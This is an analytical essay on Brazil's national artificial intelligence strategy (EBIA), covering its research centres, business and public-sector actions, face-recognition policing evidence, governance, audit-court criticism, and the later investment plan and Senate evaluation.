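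The ministry suggests that a priority programme for AI "may be necessary", with incentives to direct more of the National Fund for Scientific and Technological Development (FNDCT) and similar funds to it. The FNDCT could then support anything from training to investment in startups. The corresponding action calls for specific resources for AI and for coordination of existing initiatives, but does not mention the FNDCT or an amount, so one small grant could count as compliance.

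Three of the seven actions repeat OECD recommendations almost word for word. They call for policies that help AI move quickly from research to use, a research environment free of bias, and better interoperability and common standards. The OECD wrote these for governments in general, and the ministry did not adapt them to Brazil. Two others promote partnerships among the state, companies and universities, and incentives for systems that adopt ethical principles.

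The remaining action is to define priority areas for investment, which one might have expected the strategy itself to do. MCTI already had candidates in health, cities, industry and rural areas. In the axis on business, it notes that the national plan for the internet of things gave these areas priority, and it calls them a promising field for AI.

Two years later, the priorities were still only proposals. In EBIA's *Relatório de Atividades* (2023), the working group on research suggested nine sectors to the ministry: agribusiness and food security, health, education, the environment, energy, transport and infrastructure, public security, manufacturing and semiconductors, and digital government. It also suggested four technologies, which were Portuguese language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. These lists hardly set priorities, since the sectors cover much of the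 economy and machine learning covers much of AI. They also omit mining, which the ministry had named as a Brazilian strength. Portuguese language processing is the most useful suggestion because the group had a specific reason for it, which was that very little suitable Portuguese data existed for training language models.

The group ran a public survey from August to December 2022 to find out what the market needed. It received 115 responses from only 12 of Brazil's 27 states (counting the Federal District), and the group acknowledged that the regions were unevenly represented. The group also suggested creating an independent office or a council of ministers to set long-term goals for AI, which suggests that its members did not expect the existing arrangement to do so.

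The applied AI research centres are a more solid result, though none of the 73 actions mentions them. The July text describes eight centres, each for a different field of application, on which work had begun before the strategy. MCTI's follow-up report lists six under FAPESP, the São Paulo state research foundation. By December 2025 there were ten, according to Senado Federal, which calls them one of the most tangible parts of the strategy's implementation. MCTI created them with FAPESP and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee.

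Each centre brings together universities, companies and public bodies to work on practical problems. Centres at the University of São Paulo and the University of Campinas work on medical diagnosis, disease surveillance and biotechnology. The IARA centre, also in São Paulo, models urban systems, and SENAI CIMATEC works on industrial uses and robotics. The centres also train specialists, so they contribute to the education and workforce axes.

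It is uncertain how much credit the EBIA deserves for the centres, which have operated since 2020, a year before the strategy. The evaluation's rapporteur, Marcos Pontes, had signed the strategy as minister. The evaluation mentions publications and partnerships but does not count them, and it recommends a public dashboard of results, which would make such claims easier to check. It is more critical of the funding, which comes through calls for proposals and company co-financing, and recommends multi-year support with performance targets. The North and Centre-West still have few centres, and co-financing may make this harder to correct because centres need nearby companies willing to pay.

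### AI in business

The axis on the productive sectors promotes AI more than it analyses the sectors' problems. MCTI lists uses in nine fields, including logistics, banking, farming and translation, followed by eight uses in customer relations and five in medicine. The examples include predicting demand for stock, detecting fraud, helping lawyers search case law and recommending what farmers should plant and where. One of the medical uses, delivering medicines by drone, needs little AI. The list contains no Brazilian company and no evidence of how well any of these uses works in Brazil.

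The market figures contradict each other. The ministry expected the world AI market to grow by 21.9% a year from 2020 and reach 13.9 billion dollars in 2025. It also cites a forecast by the consultancy IDC that global investment in AI would reach 52 billion dollars by 2021. At the ministry's growth rate, the market would have been worth 13.9 / 1.219⁴, or about 6.3 billion dollars, in 2021, which is about an eighth of the investment IDC forecast.

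The gap probably comes from the source linked in the footnote, a report on conversational AI (chatbots and voice assistants). The ministry seems to have mistaken this segment for the whole market. Investment and market size are also different measures, but that does not explain such a large gap.

IDC also reported that 15.3% of medium-sized and large companies in Brazil had AI among their main initiatives in 2019, and it expected this share to double in four years. The figure would have been a reasonable baseline, but the ministry set no target for it. EBIA's research group was still quoting the 2019 figure in 2023, when the forecast period ended.

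MCTI says investment programmes should have specific objectives and indicators of success, including cost, accuracy and the effect on fundamental rights. It does not apply this sensible advice to its own four actions:

- to define or identify a public-private body to advance smart IT industries, modelled on the Brazilian Chamber of Industry 4.0;
- to encourage new AI startups through public-private partnerships;
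- to create networks between technology startups and small and medium-sized companies;
- to add incentives for AI to programmes such as Brasil Mais, so that small and medium-sized companies can improve their management and go digital.

The first of these needed little new work because, according to MCTI's follow-up report, existing chambers for cities, industry and farming were already covering the subject. The working group suggested following their discussions before creating anything else. For startups, it proposed sharing examples of successes and failures, with the number of new AI startups as the indicator, though that number would also rise if private investment alone were responsible for the growth.

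The working group found that the great majority of smaller companies were not digitally mature enough for AI, and that many kept their records by hand or, at best, in spreadsheets. It therefore recommended helping them digitise first and returning to AI in Brasil Mais later. It also proposed opening the startup networks to companies of every size and prioritising the networks in 2022, because suitable programmes already existed. This was probably realistic, but larger companies were the most ready to join.

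## Duties of the state: public services, public security and follow-up of the strategy

The last two vertical axes cover the state's own use of AI in public services and policing. Only one of their 16 actions has both a number and a date, and no other action in the strategy has both. One might expect firmer commitments here than in the axes on schools and companies, since the government itself is the user.

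### Systems already in use

MCTI describes about a dozen AI systems in federal and state bodies. The federal court of accounts (Tribunal de Contas da União, TCU), which audits the government, uses Alice to read the tender notices in the official gazettes, count them by state with the sums at risk, and produce a document that flags signs of fraud. Victor's task at the Supreme Court is to read every extraordinary appeal the court receives and find those linked to certain themes of "general repercussion", meaning constitutional questions that matter beyond the parties to the case. In the state of Pernambuco, a court uses a system called Elis, which does in 15 days work that would take 11 employees more than a year.

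The ministry calls these uses successful, but only Elis has a performance figure, and it comes without an error rate. For Alice, it would help to know how many of the flagged tenders turned out to be irregular.

Most of the systems sort court files or check contracts, suppliers and officials. The main exception is an app in Paraná that brings together more than 380 state services. TCU's survey of federal bodies also found that AI mostly improved internal processes and that there was room for more uses that reach the public directly. The ministry's examples come from an advanced minority. Of the 263 organisations surveyed, 38% had no plans to use AI and only about 8% had AI projects in place, according to Global Government Forum's *Brazil’s national AI strategy is unachievable, government study finds* (2022).

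### Twelve services by 2022

One of EBIA's actions is to implement AI in at least 12 federal public services by 2022. It repeats a target from Decree 10.332 of 2020, which established the Digital Government Strategy.

The government met the target. Secretaria de Governo Digital's *Relatório de Execução 2020-2023* marks it as complete, with 25 services, and dates all the completed initiatives in that part of the plan to 2022 or earlier. The entry contains only the total, without a list of the services or a definition of what counts as AI, so a chatbot that explains a form might count as much as a system that screens applications. Serpro, the federal government's IT company, reported in *Desenhando o futuro* (2025) that it offered more than 200 services with AI, but these cover areas such as biometrics and image recognition, so the two counts may not measure the same thing.

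The EBIA deserves little credit for this result, because the decree already contained the target and ranks above a ministerial ordinance. According to MCTI's follow-up report, the strategy's working group proposed replacing the target with a goal of encouraging federal bodies to adopt AI products and services, with no number or date. The proposed indicators included growth of "XX%" a year and adoption in "XX" services, with the figures still to be filled in. The group could have raised the number if it thought 12 services were too few.

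### Procurement, complaints and impact analysis

The other nine actions for the public sector are:

- to use AI and data analysis in making public policy;
- to set up spaces for experimenting with data and AI, and research partnerships with universities, companies and non-profit organisations;
- to review working practices before AI systems change them;
- to consider ethical criteria, as well as technical efficiency, when buying AI;
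- to create mechanisms for quickly investigating complaints about AI decisions that violate rights;
- to promote the exchange of open data between public bodies and with companies;
- to analyse the impact of AI uses that directly affect citizens or public employees;
- to establish ethical values for AI in the federal administration;
- to encourage public bodies to make their technical staff more aware of AI.

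The ethical criteria for procurement are transparency, fairness and non-discrimination. C4IR Brasil, a member of the working group, was already preparing a guide to buying AI, and the group also wanted either a rule for every federal body or clear guidance on using the existing rules. At the time, this would have affected few systems. Of the 29 organisations whose contract information TCU had, the great majority developed AI with their own staff and bought mainly infrastructure. Procurement criteria do not apply to models built in-house. The action on ethical values could cover such models, but the strategy does not specify the values.

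The complaints action would help people who have little chance of finding an error in an algorithm themselves. But MCTI sets no time limit and names no body to receive complaints, so "quickly" could mean days or months. The action covers decisions by AI systems, but it is unclear whether this includes decisions that officials make on a system's advice. In most of the ministry's own examples, the system only advises, by flagging or sorting cases for people.

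Impact analysis under this axis is broader than the data protection impact report because it does not depend on the use of personal data. It sensibly includes public employees, since the federal comptroller's office already had a system that looked for signs of misconduct by officials. However, it is unclear what counts as affecting people "directly". Alice does not punish anyone, but its alerts may lead to an investigation, and a public body could argue either way on whether that effect is direct. The ministry also does not require the analysis to be done before the system goes into use.

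The working group, coordinated by the AI association ABRIA, met once in 2021 and made little progress on these points. It postponed six of the ten actions, including those on complaints and impact analysis, until it had consulted the Digital Government Secretariat. The Secretariat was not part of the group, even though it ran the federal plan for digital services.

For the action on experimentation, the Secretaria de Governo Digital had a similar target of one data laboratory by 2023. It completed only 25% of this target because the bodies involved struggled to form a qualified, dedicated team and lacked suitable tools. It did complete six research projects with outside partners, but does not specify how many involved AI.

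### The evidence on face recognition

MCTI begins the public security axis with the possible benefits of AI. Cameras can detect a person climbing a wall or carrying a gun, microphones can recognise shots, and the police can act before a crime instead of after it. The ministry cites a study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, that found at least 75 countries using AI for surveillance. The Igarapé Institute, which studies security, counted 47 reported cases of face recognition in Brazil since 2011, 13 of them for public security. The technology led to 10% of the arrests made by one police battalion in the city of Rio de Janeiro between July and October 2019.

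The ministry then presents evidence against these uses. The Centre for Studies on Security and Citizenship (CESeC) studied four states (Bahia, Rio de Janeiro, Santa Catarina and Paraíba) where police arrested 151 people through face recognition between March and October 2019. Of the 42 whose race was known, 90.5% were Black, a category that in Brazilian statistics combines *preto* (black) and *pardo* (brown).

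This figure is alarming but difficult to interpret. It corresponds to 38 of 42 people. Among all 151, the share could be anywhere from 25% to 97%, though a share near 25% would require almost all of the other 109 people to be white. The ministry also does not compare the figure with the population of the four states or with other arrests. It is therefore impossible to tell from the figure how much is due to errors in the software and how much to the choice of where to put cameras and whom to include on the wanted list.

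The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides better evidence about the software itself. It found that false positives were much more common for people with African and Asian features than for white Europeans, and more common for women than for men. The ministry does not give the size of the differences. It attributes such bias in many cases to unrepresentative training data, citing an American set of face images in which 79.6% of the people were white.

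The most useful operational figures, given in a footnote, come from a four-day street carnival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, in 2019. A system captured more than 1.3 million faces and raised 903 alerts, and police carried out 18 warrants and arrested 15 people. Fewer than one face in 1,000 set off an alert, but more than 96% of the alerts led to neither a warrant nor an arrest. Some of these may have been correct matches with people the police failed to find.

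Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça, of FGV's law school, accuse the ministry in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil still needs a strategy* of using the research on public security uncritically. They point out that the Carnegie study was meant as a warning, while the ministry cites it only to show how far the technology has spread. They add that the ministry left out an important conclusion of the Igarapé study, that video surveillance has a limited effect on crime. This matters because the axis presents crime reduction as the main reason for accepting the risks. The accusation is less fair on discrimination, since the ministry reports both the Brazilian arrests and the NIST finding.

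### Policing outside the data protection law

The LGPD leaves the processing of personal data for public security to a separate law, which under Article 4 must respect due process, the general principles of data protection and the rights of the people concerned. Until that law is passed, the LGPD applies to policing only in a limited way, according to MCTI. Article 4 thus gives more detail on what the future law must contain than on what a person can do today after a camera wrongly identifies them.

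The Chamber of Deputies had appointed a committee of jurists to draft the law, and the committee held an international seminar in July 2020 to collect suggestions. The EBIA supports the idea in one of its six actions on public security:

- to establish supervisory mechanisms for monitoring the use of AI in public security;
- to encourage bodies that intend to use AI for monitoring to present a data protection impact report beforehand;
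- to give monitored people effective means of responding to surveillance;
- to present reports with statistics and results of the service;
- to draw up a law on data protection in public security;
- to set up a regulatory sandbox on privacy and data protection for AI systems in public security.

All six actions are safeguards and none promotes wider use of AI by the police, so the list is more cautious than the discussion before it. But several are weaker than the good practice the ministry itself describes, which includes an independent supervisory authority and prior authorisation for surveillance. The action on supervision requires neither. The government would encourage impact reports but not require them. The reports would be prepared before a system goes into use, which is an improvement on the public services axis.

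The action on monitored people, like the LGPD's right to a review, helps only those who know what happened, and most people in a crowd will probably not know about the surveillance. People in a public square also cannot easily opt out of a police camera being tested in a sandbox, whereas customers can usually choose whether to take part in a test of a financial product. The ministry proposes that risks found during a test should not lead to penalties if the operator meets minimum safety standards, but it does not set those standards.

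MCTI does not propose a ban on face recognition, or even a moratorium until the specific law exists. This axis also does not require an officer to confirm a match before making an arrest. The ministry had no power to stop state police forces from using the technology, but it could have recommended a pause, just as it recommended a law. Its position is also hard to reconcile with the governance axis, which lists security monitoring of public spaces as an example of a high-risk application that calls for precaution.

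Transparência Brasil, which campaigns for open government, coordinated the working group, with the justice ministry as deputy. The group added some detail, most specifically on the statistical reports. Police would have to disclose which AI technologies they used, where and for what purpose, how much the technologies cost, how many people they directly affected, and what effect they had on vulnerable groups. Police would also report how much of the data they collected led to police action, so the public could repeat the Feira de Santana calculation elsewhere. The group chose these reports and the impact reports as its priorities for 2022. According to MCTI's follow-up report, however, the group included no police forces, which would have to supply the information.

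### Who runs the strategy

The April ordinance leaves the science ministry to create bodies and practices for prioritising, implementing, monitoring and updating the actions. Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça considered this inadequate and compared the EBIA to a letter of intent. They noted that the federal government had created governance bodies by decree for its digital transformation system and its internet of things plan, while the EBIA did not specify who would be in charge.

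The ministry quickly addressed part of this criticism. A governance committee made up of the ministry, a network for AI innovation and invited institutions first met on 7 May 2021, a month after the ordinance. It created nine subcommittees in July, one for each axis, approved its internal rules in September and met four times that year.

The subcommittees had a structural weakness, however, because no ministry coordinated any of them. Most coordinators were associations, several from the technology industry, which could write proposals but could not instruct a school, a police force or a federal department to carry them out. Internal rules are also a weaker basis than a presidential decree for directing other ministries. TCU also objected that the EBIA itself did not formally establish structures for governance, monitoring and evaluation.

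### Objectives without measures

TCU's main criticism in its 2022 findings was that the six general objectives were not specific, measurable, achievable or time-bound. The auditors found them relevant but thought they worked more like guidelines than objectives. TCU also found no explicit link between actions and objectives, no baseline for measuring progress, no model of how the actions would produce results and no end date.

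TCU's auditors showed how the ministry could have avoided this by rewriting the action on technology training for teachers as three distance-learning programmes, in statistics, data science and AI, for at least 2,000 teachers by 2023. They suggested using figures the ministry already had as a baseline, such as Brazil's rank in the Global Innovation Index. An action such as creating a law on policing data needs no numerical target, because the law either exists or does not, but every action could have had a deadline and a responsible body.

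Global Government Forum reported this in its headline as a finding that the strategy was unachievable. That goes further than the auditors' argument, which was about how the ministry had formulated its objectives. An objective such as promoting investment is easy to achieve in some form, so nobody can show that the government has failed. TCU made no recommendations because its rules for this type of survey do not allow them.

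The science ministry (MCTI) calls the EBIA a living document, which the government should constantly monitor, evaluate and adjust because AI develops so fast. That speed is a good reason to avoid rigid targets for 2030, but it also makes regular reviews more important, and the ministry set no date for one. TCU, the federal audit court, cited Germany as a better example, which published a strategy in 2018 and updated it two years later.

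The committee's monitoring report does little to fill the gap. It is dated December 2022 but covers events only up to December 2021 and ends with priorities for 2022. Its chapter on progress consists mainly of plans. In the public security group, the indicator for every action was the percentage of each initiative completed, which would show how much work the group had done but not whether wrongful arrests had fallen.

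### Revision and the investment plan

By late 2023 the minister, Luciana Santos, had asked for a proposal to revise the EBIA, according to MCTI's *8ª Reunião do Grupo de Governança da Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2023), the minutes of a committee meeting on 5 December. The committee decided to organise workshops and hire consultants, and officials planned separate discussions with experts, industry and government.

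At the same meeting, a representative of CGEE, a strategic studies centre that supports the ministry, acknowledged the criticism that the EBIA lacked indicators and presented some from other countries that might fit it. NIC.br, the organisation that manages Brazil's .br internet domain, was building an AI observatory and arranging a budget and a dedicated team for 2024. The observatory was among the actions in the governance axis, and the committee had made it a priority, so it is one of the clearer cases of a planned action leading to actual work.

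The investment plan (PBIA) then gave Brazilian AI policy the funding that the EBIA lacked. Senado Federal puts the total at about 23 billion reais for 2024 to 2028, combining public budgets, public and private credit, and company contributions. The plan has five axes: infrastructure and development, training, public services, business innovation, and support for regulation and governance. Public security does not have its own axis. The plan also drew on the work to revise the EBIA, even though that work had not led to a new strategy.

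The Senate's December 2025 evaluation assessed the EBIA and the PBIA together, using official documents and public hearings. It found that eight of nine criteria were partly met, including objectives, monitoring, participation and budgeting, and that one, risk management, was insufficiently met. The rapporteur, Marcos Pontes, had an obvious conflict of interest because he had signed the EBIA four years earlier. The report nevertheless repeats much of TCU's criticism, including the lack of quantified targets, a baseline and a formal division of responsibilities.

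The eight grades are identical, so they do not distinguish the stronger parts of the policy from the weaker ones, or the strategy from the plan. The evaluation is also inconsistent about the PBIA. It first credits the plan with turning the strategy into operational targets, but later finds that both documents lack quantified targets.

The low rating for risk management is better supported. The Senado Federal found that the policy acknowledged ethical and operational risks but had no systematic way to manage them. It found no sign of stress tests or contingency plans for critical failures, and no public record of incidents and how the government had resolved them. In discussing these risks, the evaluation lists health, social assistance, education and the environment as sensitive sectors. It omits policing, although some of the EBIA's strongest evidence of harm came from that area.

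The evaluation's six recommendations to the president include a public dashboard of AI indicators, a permanent body to coordinate the ministries, and rules on algorithm audits and impact assessments. The EBIA had already called for indicators and impact analysis in 2021. The evaluation still treated the 2021 strategy as current, two years after the minister had asked for a revision.
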